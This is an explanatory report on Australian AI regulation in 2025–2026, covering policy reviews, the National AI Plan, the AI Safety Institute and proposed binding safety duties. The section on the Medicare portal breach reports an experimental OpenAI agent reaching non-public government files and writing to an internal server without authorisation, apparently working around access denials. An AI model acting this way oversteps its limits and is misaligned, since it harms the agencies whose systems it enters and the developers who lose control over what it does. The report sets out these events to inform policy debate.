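Chalmers welcomed the interim report and, in *Press conference, Canberra* (2025), described a "sensible middle path" between people who would let AI rip and people who pretended they could turn back the clock. He would not commit to a gap analysis that day, but he promised one at the government's economic roundtable later that month. AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork* reported that some unions and academics still wanted a single overarching law and that one expert called the new review dithering. In 2023, DISR had already asked the public where existing law fell short.

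Husic argued that "a solid framework up front" for high-risk AI was better than a "Whac-A-Mole" approach of dealing with each problem as it appeared, as *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* reported. As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a fast, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission rejected this because nobody could know how the guardrails would fit with other laws until the analysis was finished.

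In their submissions, Amazon, the Business Council and the Tech Council preferred that the gap analyses be finished first, while the Australian Council of Trade Unions and several child-safety groups did not want to wait for legislation. The Law Council supported the analyses but had reservations about pausing the guardrails.

Treasury began reviewing consumer law in October 2024 and published its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) a year later. It concluded that the law was broadly capable of handling AI, because its bans on misleading conduct and its guarantees of quality apply to any product. Treasury saw no need for new powers for the consumer regulator, but found gaps in the law's definitions, which don't always make clear whether AI software is a good or a service, or who along a supply chain counts as the manufacturer.

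Treasury also thought manufacturers' defences might need technical changes. For example, a company might sell a safe household robot and later send it a software update that makes it dangerous. If liability depends on whether the robot was defective when it was supplied, the company could escape liability even though it controlled the update.

This review is good evidence for the Commission's view that general laws can cope with new technology. But it covered only one law, excluded financial products, and took a year. The consumer guarantees would also do little for the rejected job applicant, who has not bought anything. By December 2025 the Commission could name only two other completed reviews, by the health department and the medicines regulator.

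### From ten guardrails to six practices

In October 2025 the National AI Centre published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six practices:

1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

A supermarket using the hiring tool would still name someone responsible for it, consider whom it might harm, tell applicants about it, check its results and let recruiters overrule it. The guidance came with editable policy templates, and the government offered a million free places in a short online course based on it. In December the Centre added a guide to labelling AI-generated content. The guidance is easier for small businesses to use in its new format but is still voluntary.

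### The National AI Plan

The government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

For the first goal, the government promised to attract investment in data centres, open up valuable public datasets for trials, and fund partnerships between businesses and researchers through an "AI Accelerator", with grant rounds in 2026 and 2027. For the second, it promised help for small firms, training, and continuing talks between employers, unions and government about AI at work. For safety, it would rely on existing laws and regulators, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute.

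Most of the money came from existing programs. In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government listed $362 million in research grants, $47 million for graduate training and $1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, within a national investment fund. The AI Safety Institute's budget was small by comparison.

In the same response, the government cited a finding by Jobs and Skills Australia, its workforce adviser, that only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, with the largest effects on employment at least a decade away. That analysis was based on the abilities of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Newer models were already much more capable, so GPT-4 was a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

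The Australian Computer Society welcomed the plan but wanted more investment in skills (*Australia's New National AI Plan*, 2025). Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the government's faith in existing laws as "glib assurances" (Australian Mining Review, *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*). ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* pointed out that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had passed AI laws, though Britain and the United States had no comprehensive ones.

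The government described Australia's privacy protections as "robust" while its Attorney-General was working to modernise them. Ed Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner, told ABC News that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and that updating it might be the biggest single step the government could take.

### A test of existing law: deepfakes and chatbots

Online safety is probably the field where existing law has worked best. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, order people and websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including fakes, and ask a court to impose penalties. The Commissioner took a man to court in 2023 for posting deepfake sexual images of prominent Australian women, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay $343,500.

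The Commissioner has also acted against "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. In 2025 she formally warned a British company whose services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. People had used them to make fake nudes of schoolchildren. The company faced penalties of up to $49.5 million, and in November it blocked Australian users.

Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, can cause harm through private conversations rather than published images. In October 2025 the Commissioner ordered four companion providers, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require such services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors. General-purpose assistants can cause similar harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told ABC News that its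 researchers had posed as young people and obtained self-harm advice from ChatGPT within two minutes. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was strengthening them.

The federal offence covers sharing a deepfake but not making one, so only state law could apply to someone who makes one and keeps it. In April 2026 the government was still promising to restrict access to nudify tools through app stores and search engines, and to legislate a "digital duty of care" that would require platforms to prevent harm instead of waiting for complaints.

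These cases only partly support the existing-law approach. The eSafety Commissioner has a specialised statute, investigators and large penalties, and can act before a victim goes to court. The rejected job applicant has no equivalent regulator for AI in hiring.

### The AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the institute on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, their announcement, said the institute would test new AI systems, share information and advise on changes to the law. It also promised the institute the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like a role in enforcement.

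*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a Department of Industry, Science and Resources paper released under freedom of information law, states that the institute would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with no statutory powers, no part in compliance or enforcement, and no advice service for the public. In April 2026 the government told Parliament that the institute "will not be a regulator".

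It has four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and reports of harm.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from regulators and tracks whether they act on known risks.

Suppose the testers found that a popular AI agent could be tricked into revealing customers' bank details. The institute could alert the privacy and consumer regulators, track their responses, and give the National AI Centre advice to publish for businesses. It could not order the developer to fix the agent or compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

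The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Officials were still planning its recruitment, governance and computer systems in the week of the announcement. They expected the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026.

By mid-2026 the AI Safety Institute had its own technical specialists and was working with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the federal cyber intelligence agency, according to the institute's *About us* page. The page listed joint international tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. Australian researchers had contributed to some of those tests before the institute existed, so they are weak evidence of what it has built itself. The institute also works with frontier AI companies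 under voluntary agreements. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April 2026.

### The campaign for an institute

Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with long-term risks, had wanted such a body for years. It told the Productivity Commission that AI could help people carry out attacks and that the technology might be outpacing regulators. Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety, a coalition it coordinates, asked the next government in an open letter for an independent safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. The coalition also published a scorecard of parties' and candidates' positions on both demands.

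The campaigners got an institute, but it was not independent, and they did not get an Act. Their influence is harder to establish. DISR's briefing cited the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, as the campaigners had, which is consistent with the campaign having influenced the decision. But officials could have known of the declarations without the campaign, and the government, which was about to abandon the guardrails, had its own reasons to announce something on safety.

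The research community they drew on is small and spread across several institutions. ADM+S and the Human Technology Institute focus on law and policy, while CSIRO's Data61 focuses on responsible AI engineering. The Gradient Institute, a non-profit, focuses on technical safety, including the risks of many AI agents working together. The AI Safety Institute sponsors the Australian AI Safety Forum, where researchers meet officials and companies.

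### What Australians told pollsters

In early 2024, the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) polled 1,141 Australian adults, in a sample designed to be representative. Almost nine in ten supported a new government body to regulate AI, and about eight in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the Australians, 77% thought AI regulation was necessary and 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. Also, 30% believed the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

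The Productivity Commission cited an Ipsos survey for Google in which 49% of Australian respondents had used AI in the previous year, slightly above the average for 21 countries.

The polls are hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law was enough to win public trust, but they help much less in choosing between an AI Act and stronger existing regulators. Few respondents would have known what the law already covered, and they could agree that someone should regulate AI without weighing safeguards against higher prices or slower adoption, the trade-off that worried the Commission.

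## July to December 2026: the Medicare portal breach and the promise of binding rules

### The July turn

Seven months after the National AI Plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved AI policy into his own department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI would coordinate their design, and he aimed to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027.

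He argued that Australia should act quickly because it can set terms while AI companies, which need land and electricity, are still deciding where to build. Once the data centres are built, he said, the government can't reopen the negotiation. He compared AI with social media, which he thought governments should have restricted a decade earlier.

White & Case's *Australian AI Update* told clients that Australia was changing course. When an interviewer asked Ayres that day whether Husic had been right about guardrails, he replied that the new standards were for large data centres. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on the independent MP's website, reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had recently said that "every relevant agency and regulator" would pursue AI safety under existing laws, strengthened where necessary. In July,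 the government was planning binding rules for data centres and copyright but had not yet changed its approach to safety, which relied on existing laws.

### Data centres and sovereign compute

In 2024 investors led by Blackstone agreed to buy AirTrunk, a Sydney-based data-centre operator, in a deal that valued the company at more than $24 billion. In December 2025 OpenAI and NextDC, another Australian operator, announced plans for a campus in western Sydney costing about $7 billion.

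In *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release that accompanied the speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, cut their consumption when the grid needed it, and use water as efficiently as possible. In the speech, Albanese added that they should put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the premiers endorsed nationally consistent standards on 26 August.

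Companies could meet the energy rule much more easily if the government measured compliance annually rather than hourly, and Albanese did not specify which he meant. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to match that. But it would produce nothing at night, when the data centre would still need power from elsewhere. Albanese therefore also asked for "firming", which means batteries or other supply to cover the gaps.

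Supporters of "sovereign compute" want more of the computing power used for AI to be in Australia. Albanese argued that a country that always depends on others will always be vulnerable. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought a safety regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. She wanted Australia to attract the computing power that companies use to train models.

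Critics doubt that the benefits will reach Australians. Independent senator David Pocock said data centres were already adding to inflation and home-building costs, according to *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. The proposed energy rules would do little about competition for builders and electricians. Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch told AAP in *Getting this right* that governments shouldn't make deals with technology companies behind closed doors.

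A foreign company could train a model in a Sydney data centre, own both the chips and the finished model, and run copies of it anywhere, so hosting the data centre would not by itself give Australia control over the model. The government's leverage would come from conditions it sets before construction, so Albanese's point about timing is probably stronger than his point about sovereignty.

### Copyright and the training bargain

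Companies copy huge quantities of text, music and images to train a model. Australia has no general "fair use" defence like the American one, so a company that makes those copies in Australia usually needs permission. Australian copyright law mostly doesn't apply to copying done overseas.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission sought views on a text and data mining exception, which would have let companies copy works to train AI without permission or payment. Creators objected, and in October the government ruled out the exception. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes that decision as giving creators and media workers certainty.

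It didn't end the dispute, because there are several ways to pay for a work. Suppose a company wants to train a model on a novel. Under current law, the novelist can refuse or name her price. Under a statutory licence, like the one Australian schools use for copying, the company could use the book without her permission as long as it paid her a fee.

Albanese said in July that no company should train on Australian work without the artist's control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. Taken literally, that rules out a statutory licence as well as a free exception. Yet the Office of AI is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page. Anthropic had said its investment would depend on certainty about copyright policy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan*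 (2026), and Arabia called current licensing arrangements the main barrier to training in Australia.

The government can achieve both aims only if companies and creators agree on a price. Creators have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes the terms can train its model in another country and still sell it to Australians. But loosening Australian law would take away creators' right to refuse in exchange for payments that nobody has yet specified. Mills reports that the government has adopted a three-year monitoring approach to AI and intellectual property, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that the law would spell out artists' rights "plain as day".

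### The breach

In another July speech, Charlton warned that AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". He wanted to act before this behaviour spread beyond the testing lab. But an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had already broken into an Australian government portal a few weeks earlier, and the government didn't yet know.

The fullest chronology is in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026):

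- **18 June:** The agent reached public and non-public files at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes data on the public health insurance scheme. It also wrote files to an internal server.
- **10 September:** OpenAI notified the government through a public mailbox.
- **15 September:** Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, reported the notification to the government's cyber security centre.
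- **10 November:** The government published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review that it had commissioned in September, and accepted them all.

OpenAI said the agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI said it had not authorised the model's actions.

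The known harm was small. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached medical records, though an investigation was still under way in November. The information the agent took has since become public, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express. A similar intrusion into a system holding patients' records could have done far more harm.

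The delay did more to damage trust. OpenAI's message arrived 84 days after the breach, in a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long, and OpenAI apologised. Services Australia then took another five days to alert the cyber security centre, a delay that rules for AI companies would not fix.

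It is also unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person did and knew, which makes them hard to apply when a model acts in a way its developer didn't authorise. The review asked agencies to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that didn't take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by its models. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions rather than on anyone's intent to break into a computer.

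Many of the recommendations were only to consider a change. One was to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). Accepting it did not make reporting mandatory. Others concerned the government's own weaknesses and included AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems reachable from the internet. The review also recommended that the AI Safety Institute work out what capacity it needed for research and testing.

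### The six duties

On the day he released the recommendations, Albanese went further than they did. He announced that the Australian AI Standards would include binding safety duties and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce them. As So and Mills describe them, companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks
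3. notify the government rapidly of significant incidents
4. submit their models to independent evaluation
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
6. update their practices as technology and standards change

The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Official documents use "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models of the day, according to The New Indian Express. A company couldn't use that definition to work out whether the law applied to its next model. The government could instead define the term by training compute, test results or a list of companies, but any of these could miss a capable model or cover a harmless one.

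The government had only announced the regulator when So wrote that it "has established" one. Mills reported that, as of 21 November, there was no bill text and the penalties and enforcement arrangements were unsettled. The government still has to decide whether the regulator will absorb the AI Safety Institute, commission it to test models or work separately from it. A bill early in 2027 would need to pass both houses, and the duties might start some time after that.

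The law's reach beyond Australia will be just as important. OpenAI was presumably running the experimental model overseas, and it wasn't selling that model to Australians. The phrase "operating in Australia" could cover everything a company does once it has Australian customers, or only the products it offers them. If it covers only those products, the new law would not apply to the kind of incident that prompted it.

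The new duties cover much less of the economy than the mandatory guardrails of 2024 would have done:

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation |
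| Incident reports | Deployers tell developers about serious failures | Companies tell the government |
| Notice and complaints for people affected | Yes | None announced |
| Enforcement | Three legal options | A new AI safety regulator |

The new duties would not cover the firm behind the CV-scanning tool unless it also built frontier models, nor would they cover the supermarket that used the tool. A rejected applicant would gain no right to an explanation. But for frontier companies, the new duties could be stricter than those DISR proposed in 2024. That proposal concentrated on checks before a product went on sale, and several of those checks might never have applied to an experimental model that OpenAI kept for its own use.

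### What the duties would have changed

The notification duty would have made the clearest difference by shortening the 84-day delay, though by how much depends on the deadline and on when OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

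Chetan Arora, a software engineering academic at Monash University, pointed out in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), a republished university media release, that a report comes after the event. He considered the breach a failure of permissions as well as reporting, because the agent had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop when the portal denied it access. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs a human's approval and what it must never do. He also wanted every agent to be required to stop and report back when a system denied it access.

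The duty to maintain security controls might achieve something similar, because it covers development as well as deployment. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. A regulator could require this of every frontier company. Arora's documents would help investigators establish what a company had allowed, but an agent that ignores its instructions could also ignore a written boundary, so the limit has to be in software that the agent can't override.

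Independent evaluation might have exposed the model's tendency to work around obstacles, but only if evaluators could test the model before the agent had live internet access. If companies had to submit only models they were about to release, evaluators would never have seen this one. Risk management might have led OpenAI to ask whether a research task needed open internet access. The duties to publish frameworks and update practices would mainly have helped outsiders compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises.

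Geoff Webb, also at Monash, wanted the law to make developers and deployers clearly responsible for what their systems do. The six duties don't settle who would compensate the victims of a more damaging breach, and a company could comply with all six and still cause harm.

### The Joint Select Committee

Parliament had begun its own inquiry before the government learned of the breach. Both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. The Coalition initiated the committee and the government agreed to support it, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Clayton Utz. The committee had until 30 November to cover 13 areas, including national security, copyright and whether existing laws were adequate.

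The committee gave Albanese early advice in a letter it published on 13 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also thought security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. A company could avoid this condition by training its models elsewhere.

Pocock complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP, describes a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. The committee's chair, Labor's Jo Briskey, and her Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted they were working independently. The markings are good evidence that the office reviewed a draft, but they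 don't show that it changed the committee's advice. Even so, a committee meant to scrutinise the government weakens its authority if the prime minister's staff comment on its recommendations first.

The final report, released by 24 November, contained more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported an AI safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced one, and proposed a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also recommended a mechanism to make AI companies pay Australian creators for training on their work, with penalties for those that don't comply.

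Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. He wanted a 5% levy on data-centre revenue and a pause on all data-centre approvals until strict rules were in place. The rules would ban gas as a primary power source and stop companies from gaming the requirement for new renewable energy, for example by claiming credit for a wind farm that someone would have built anyway. He opposed any change to copyright law without full consultation and the consent of most rights holders, and preferred to enforce the current law and help creators negotiate licences. His copyright proposals would protect creators' right to refuse the use of their work, but would offer little to those whose work companies have already copied overseas.

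### Unions and employers

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) has campaigned since 2024 for AI protections in law and a regulator to enforce them. Before the government's economic roundtable in August 2025, it proposed compulsory "AI Implementation Agreements", which would require employers to consult staff before introducing AI and to make commitments on matters such as job security and retraining.

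The ACTU supported the new regulator in a media release of 10 November, *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, and called regulation a precondition for frontier training in Australia. It also pointed to job losses at National Australia Bank, ANZ and Canva, and to 850 jobs that Qantas planned to cut and outsource as it used more AI. EconoTimes attributed the Qantas change to a deal with the consultancy Accenture, so it is unclear how many of those jobs AI would replace.

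Albanese had been more optimistic in July, when he cited a new employment department analysis that found high graduate employment and growth in software jobs. Particular firms can still have serious job losses when national figures are strong, and those figures don't measure whether AI has made the remaining jobs more intense or less secure.

The six duties wouldn't give workers a say in how their employers use AI. A bank could use a frontier model to monitor its call-centre staff without consulting them, even if the model's developer met every safety duty. The joint committee heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them, and recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation. The Senate committee had gone further in 2024 by recommending that AI that affects people's rights at work be treated as high-risk.

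Simon Crow, a director at the payroll company ADP, which sells workplace software, agreed that employers should involve staff early and explain how AI might affect their roles. He cited ADP research in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year. Crow did not call for a legal duty to consult, which is the ACTU's central demand. Employers have less reason to object to consultation while it remains voluntary.
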